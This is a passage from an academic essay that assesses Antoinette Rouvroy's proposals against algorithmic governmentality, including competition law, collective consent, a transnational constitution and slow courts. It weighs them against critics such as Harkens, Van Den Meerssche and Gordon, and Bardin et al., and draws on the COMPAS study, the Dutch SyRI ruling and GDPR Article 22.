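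Hildebrandt (2020) names two dangers in the subtitle of *Code-Driven Law*, "Freezing the Future and Scaling the Past". A rule in code can freeze the future because it keeps applying today's wording to cases that nobody foresaw. Software that learns from old judgments can repeat their mistakes on a much larger scale. Either might be more predictable than a court, but Hildebrandt asks for more than predictability.

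Rouvroy's argument needs some uncertainty. Compliance must be uncertain, since otherwise nobody could disobey. The outcome of a disputed case must stay open until the court has heard both sides, and the rule itself must stay open to revision. But her argument does not need secret rules, or judges whose sentences depend on their mood. A tenant who does not know the rule cannot deliberately break it, and her right to appear in court is of little use if she cannot count on the court to sit. Rouvroy complains that profiles are hidden and constantly changing, so she should want legal rules to be public and fairly stable.

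The objection from certainty therefore misses Rouvroy's main argument, but it does count against her praise of the backlog. Courts need time to hear witnesses, hesitate and write down reasons, and a court that skipped these steps to save time would lose what she is defending. But when a file waits two years for a free courtroom, the court isn't using that time for any of these steps.

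## Whether the proposal can be put into practice

A court can hear the tenant or the prisoner, but most of what Rouvroy criticises never reaches one. Nobody sues over a fare that rose by 50 euros, or over an offer that never appeared on a screen. If she wants to save the common, she needs an answer for these cases too, and interviewers have pressed her for one.

### From fines to a constitution

Rouvroy gives her most practical answers in a 2020 Green European Journal interview, *Algorithmic Governmentality and the Death of Politics*. She wants the European Union to rely less on ethics and AI task forces and more on strong competition law with suitable fines. She also wants it to invest in European databases, expertise and AI. Officials could start at once, because the EU already has competition law and the means to enforce it.

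But competition law doesn't stop anyone from profiling, though it can keep a few companies from becoming more powerful than states, which also worries Rouvroy. Ten small insurers have at least as much reason as one large one to find out who is risky, since whoever prices risk most precisely takes the lowest-risk customers from the others. More competition could therefore make her example of the insurer and the victim of domestic violence more likely to come true.

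In the same interview, she proposes giving data the status of toxic waste, because it cannot be taken back once it is released. Governments and companies treat it as an asset. She returns to the idea in *Re-Imagining a 'We' Beyond the Gathering of Reductions*, a 2022 interview published by Athanasiadou, Klumbytė and Rouvroy in the journal *Footprint*. There she adds that getting rid of data costs more than storing it, and she calls the comparison a provocation.

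A law modelled on waste disposal might charge companies for the data they hold, so that keeping everything by default would no longer be the cheap option. Rouvroy doesn't develop this idea. She asks only for rules on how people may use data and for openness about its usefulness, origin and destination. Nor does she explain why Europe should build its own databases to catch up with its competitors if data is like toxic waste.

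She recommends that citizens meet to make something tangible, such as a house or a vegetable garden, because outrage on Facebook only "feeds the beast". This is the common in its most concrete form, since people who share a garden have to decide together what to plant where. Anyone can start such a project right away, but it leaves the lender's software unchanged. She also advises readers to be less fascinated by AI, and cites Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Facebook, for the view that AI will never be more intelligent than a cat. That forecast has held up poorly, and her argument is stronger without it, since she objects to government by prediction however clever the software is.

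When the *Footprint* interviewers asked her for proposals as well as critique, her answers were larger and vaguer. "Very tentatively", she suggests a transnational constitution that would bind companies as well as states and citizens. She says the biggest technology companies now hold something like the powers of a legislature, a government and a court, and answer only to their shareholders. She thinks ordinary regulation would not be enough, because a constitution binds whoever holds power now for the sake of people who come later. She is thinking of future generations and of people in poorly connected regions, who leave no digital trace and so are left out of the calculations. She would also treat networks such as 5G as a constitutional matter, since they change how everyone lives but are introduced as if nobody had a choice.

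Rouvroy doesn't say who would write this constitution, or which court would hold a company to it. The vagueness is partly deliberate. She calls the constitutional moment "aporetic" because a people has to bind itself in the name of a people that does not exist yet, a contradiction no procedure can remove. A judge would still need to know who may speak for people not yet born.

Rouvroy's proposal for collective consent is easier to put into practice. Under European data law, people consent individually to the processing of their own data. She objects that the value of one person's data depends on its correlations with other people's, so one person's consent also concerns others. She would make free, prior and informed consent a collective right as well as an individual one, on the principle that a government is legitimate only if the governed consent.

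Suppose our landlord wants to score his tenants by where they shop. If he needs only individual consent, each tenant signs or looks for another flat, and the few who sign may supply enough data for him to score the rest. If he needs collective consent, he has to put the scheme to all of them, and they have to meet and argue about it. Requiring collective consent would thus create the kind of occasion for debate that profiling removes.

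Deciding who belongs to the group is difficult. One landlord's tenants are easy to find, but Rouvroy herself says that a profile "is not really anyone", and often nobody knows whom a profile will affect until the software has run. She doesn't say who would vote, or whether a majority could bind a tenant who refuses.

Her vaguest suggestion comes from the Paris debate in Rouvroy and Stiegler, where she calls for "material, logistical, and archival techniques of failure". She also wants techniques of wandering, because someone strolling through a city meets strangers in a way that someone following a map on a phone does not. Her only example of a technique is her friend's crossed-out drawings. She praises courts for letting people start again, so by her own standards it would be bad for an archive of failures to keep everyone's mistakes on display. The idea works only if the failures of those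 who govern stay on record while those of the governed fade, and she does not make this distinction.

### Who pays for the hesitation

In the same debate, Rouvroy blames "a sort of laziness" for the growing reliance on algorithms. Harkens attributes profiling to a lack of time and money, which explains more of this reliance, at least among lawyers. He describes software that searches documents, analyses how particular judges behave and helps firms screen out risky cases.

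That last use should worry Rouvroy most. A firm that turns away our tenant because the software gives her poor odds has prevented the hearing at which she might have changed the rule. Telling the firm to think harder won't help if it would lose money on her case, but public money for legal aid might. Rouvroy defends slow courts, but somebody has to pay for them, and her practical proposals leave this out.

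Harkens also fears what he calls lock-in. Once judges have accepted a kind of algorithmic evidence, respect for precedent pushes later judges to accept it too. He wants lawyers to resist from inside the system, and imagines an advocate who lets the other side rely on such evidence so as to attack its accuracy at trial. His main example of inaccuracy is a study by the news organisation ProPublica of the risk scores that courts used in Broward County, Florida. The scores were meant to predict whether defendants would commit new crimes within two years. They wrongly marked black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants, although none of the 137 questions behind the score asked about race. The company that sold the software refused to disclose how it calculated the score.

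Rouvroy can reply that even a corrected score cannot replace a hearing. This is a fair point about the limits of Harkens's method, but it understates what the journalists did. They turned errors that would otherwise have disappeared one by one into a public dispute over how courts should treat people. That makes their study a better example of a technique of failure than any Rouvroy offers.

The two also disagreed about whether algorithmic government is a new kind of power. Rouvroy had contrasted it with neoliberal government, which produces the subjects it needs. Harkens answered that algorithms suit neoliberal government perfectly, because they steer people from a distance through economic calculation and require only that people take part in the market. By 2022 Rouvroy had come close to his view. In Athanasiadou and colleagues, she uses "digital neoliberalism" as a synonym for algorithmic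 governmentality and calls it merely the latest recombination of capitalism. If so, her fines and competition law are more relevant than they first appear, since they at least change what is profitable.

### Profiles that keep changing

Another doubt is whether courts can check systems that never stop changing. Van Den Meerssche and Gordon (2023), in *The Contemporary Values of Operadiction Regimes*, list Rouvroy in a footnote among writers who find values such as slowness, delay and contestation in "court-centered evaluations". Van Den Meerssche and Gordon think such critics judge a system by values from outside it, and they doubt that this still works.

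They coined "operadiction" for systems that constantly rebuild their picture of the world and act on it at once. Their main example is the European Union's plan for "virtual borders", which connects databases of visas, biometric data and criminal records. Older criticism looked for gaps between a system's picture of the world and reality. They argue that hardly any gap remains in these systems, because the picture changes with each new piece of data and immediately shapes the situation it describes. They want critics to study how such a system forms its patterns and which futures it closes off.

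Van Den Meerssche and Gordon's conclusion is less hostile to Rouvroy than the footnote suggests. They say that they do not mean to overthrow earlier criticism entirely, and part of their own argument rests on a distinction they borrow from her, between reflection and reflex. Her account of courts also allows a reply. The pattern may change by the minute, but when a border guard turns a traveller away, that is a single act on a particular day. A court can demand the reasons for that act even if the pattern behind it has since disappeared, and if nobody can supply them, it can rule that officials may not refuse people in this way. The reply fails only where nobody notices the refusal, as when an offer never appears on someone's screen.

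The study of digital border controls that described "clusters", which Van Den Meerssche also co-wrote, goes further and warns against defending the liberal subject at all. Drawing on Black studies, it argues that European thinkers modelled the free, rational person on white people and defined the category by excluding others, so admitting more people does not repair the category. Adding more dark-skinned faces to facial recognition training data, for instance, exposes people who may be safer if they are not recognised. The study looks instead to illegibility, to loose collectives that no one can easily classify, and to what the Martinican writer Édouard Glissant called a right to opacity.

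Only part of this applies to Rouvroy. The study acknowledges in a note that she too calls the autonomous subject a fiction. It also says that she "cherishes" the privileged perspectives of causality and intention, but in the passage it quotes she calls them *previously* privileged, which describes a change without asking to reverse it. In Athanasiadou and colleagues, she accuses European data law of nostalgia for the liberal subject.

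Rouvroy and the study differ on visibility. Rouvroy's remedy for algorithmic government is to give visibility, and the authority to speak, to whatever the data leave out. But a migrant without papers may prefer to be left out, and Rouvroy's picture of the courtroom overlooks the fact that having to give an account of yourself is less safe for some people than for others. Opacity has a drawback too, since people who stay off every record can hardly go to court to change the rules that made them hide. By its own account, the study does not try to explain how people could practise opacity, so it is no more practical on this point than Rouvroy's proposal.

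### Another politics from Simondon

Other readers of Simondon have made the sharpest criticism of Rouvroy's remedies. In *Governamentalità algoritmica e governo degli algoritmi*, Bardin, Ferrari and Rodríguez (2024) largely share the spirit of her work with Berns. But they think Rouvroy and Berns too readily believe what the promoters of algorithms say the software can do, and so treat its political effect as the same everywhere.

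Bardin and colleagues blame this on a partial reading of Simondon. Rouvroy and Berns rely on his account of how individuals form, and Bardin and colleagues add his account of machines. Simondon considered full automatism a low grade of technical perfection, because a better machine keeps a margin of indeterminacy and stays open to its surroundings. He thought the meaning of automation was more economic or social than technical. On this view, if machine learning now mostly adapts people to existing norms, a certain kind of politics has restricted it to that use, and another kind could broaden its use again.

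The three therefore propose a "government of algorithms". They want people to study actual algorithms one by one, since each selects from the world and adds something to it, and to change machines and institutions together. For the reoffending score, this might mean replacing the single number with a tool that shows a judge where earlier judges disagreed about similar prisoners. They don't describe such a tool themselves, and they admit that it remains to be seen whether any algorithm can invent new ends.

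They also complain that Rouvroy's constructive proposals lean towards legislation, and say that more radical constitutional, administrative and technical change is needed. This is unfair, because in the *Footprint* interview, published two years earlier, she says that constitutional questions should interest us more than regulation. She also does not regard algorithms as harmful in themselves. When Athanasiadou suggests that computation could serve the commons, Rouvroy agrees that "it is a matter of use". She grants that algorithms reveal regularities nobody could see unaided, and hopes that this "alien thinking" might one day feed the imagination.

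But Bardin and colleagues doubt that politics can simply put a finished technology to a different use, and they have a point. Even if a constitution laid down who may use the reoffending score, the judge would still receive one. Rouvroy says more about the purposes people should set for machines than about how engineers might build them differently. One practical advantage of her approach is that a court can apply it to systems that already exist.

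### What a court can stop

In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the use of SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. The case suits Rouvroy's argument better than an appeal by one claimant would, because the ruling also protected people who would never have gone to court or known that they had a reason to. A successful appeal against one decision would have left the software running on everybody else.

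The case also shows the drawback of relying on courts. The judges ruled on a system that the authorities had already built, and no ruling can undo the suspicion that people have lived under in the meantime. Rouvroy values delay because it gives people time to hesitate, but when a court deliberates about a system that is already running, the delay harms the people being watched. Hesitation would do more good before the system starts. Her proposal for collective consent would make room for it then, if someone could say whose consent the authorities would need.

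European law also offers individuals a remedy. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data law of 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, much as the 1995 directive did. Because of the word "solely", whether this right secures the encounter Rouvroy wants depends on what the human being in the process contributes. An official who approves a hundred scores an hour is not hearing anyone. In Athanasiadou and colleagues, Rouvroy says that the urgent question is now how to keep "life in the loop" rather than the human. An official could do little with that slogan, but more with the duty her argument places on judges to hear the person and give reasons.
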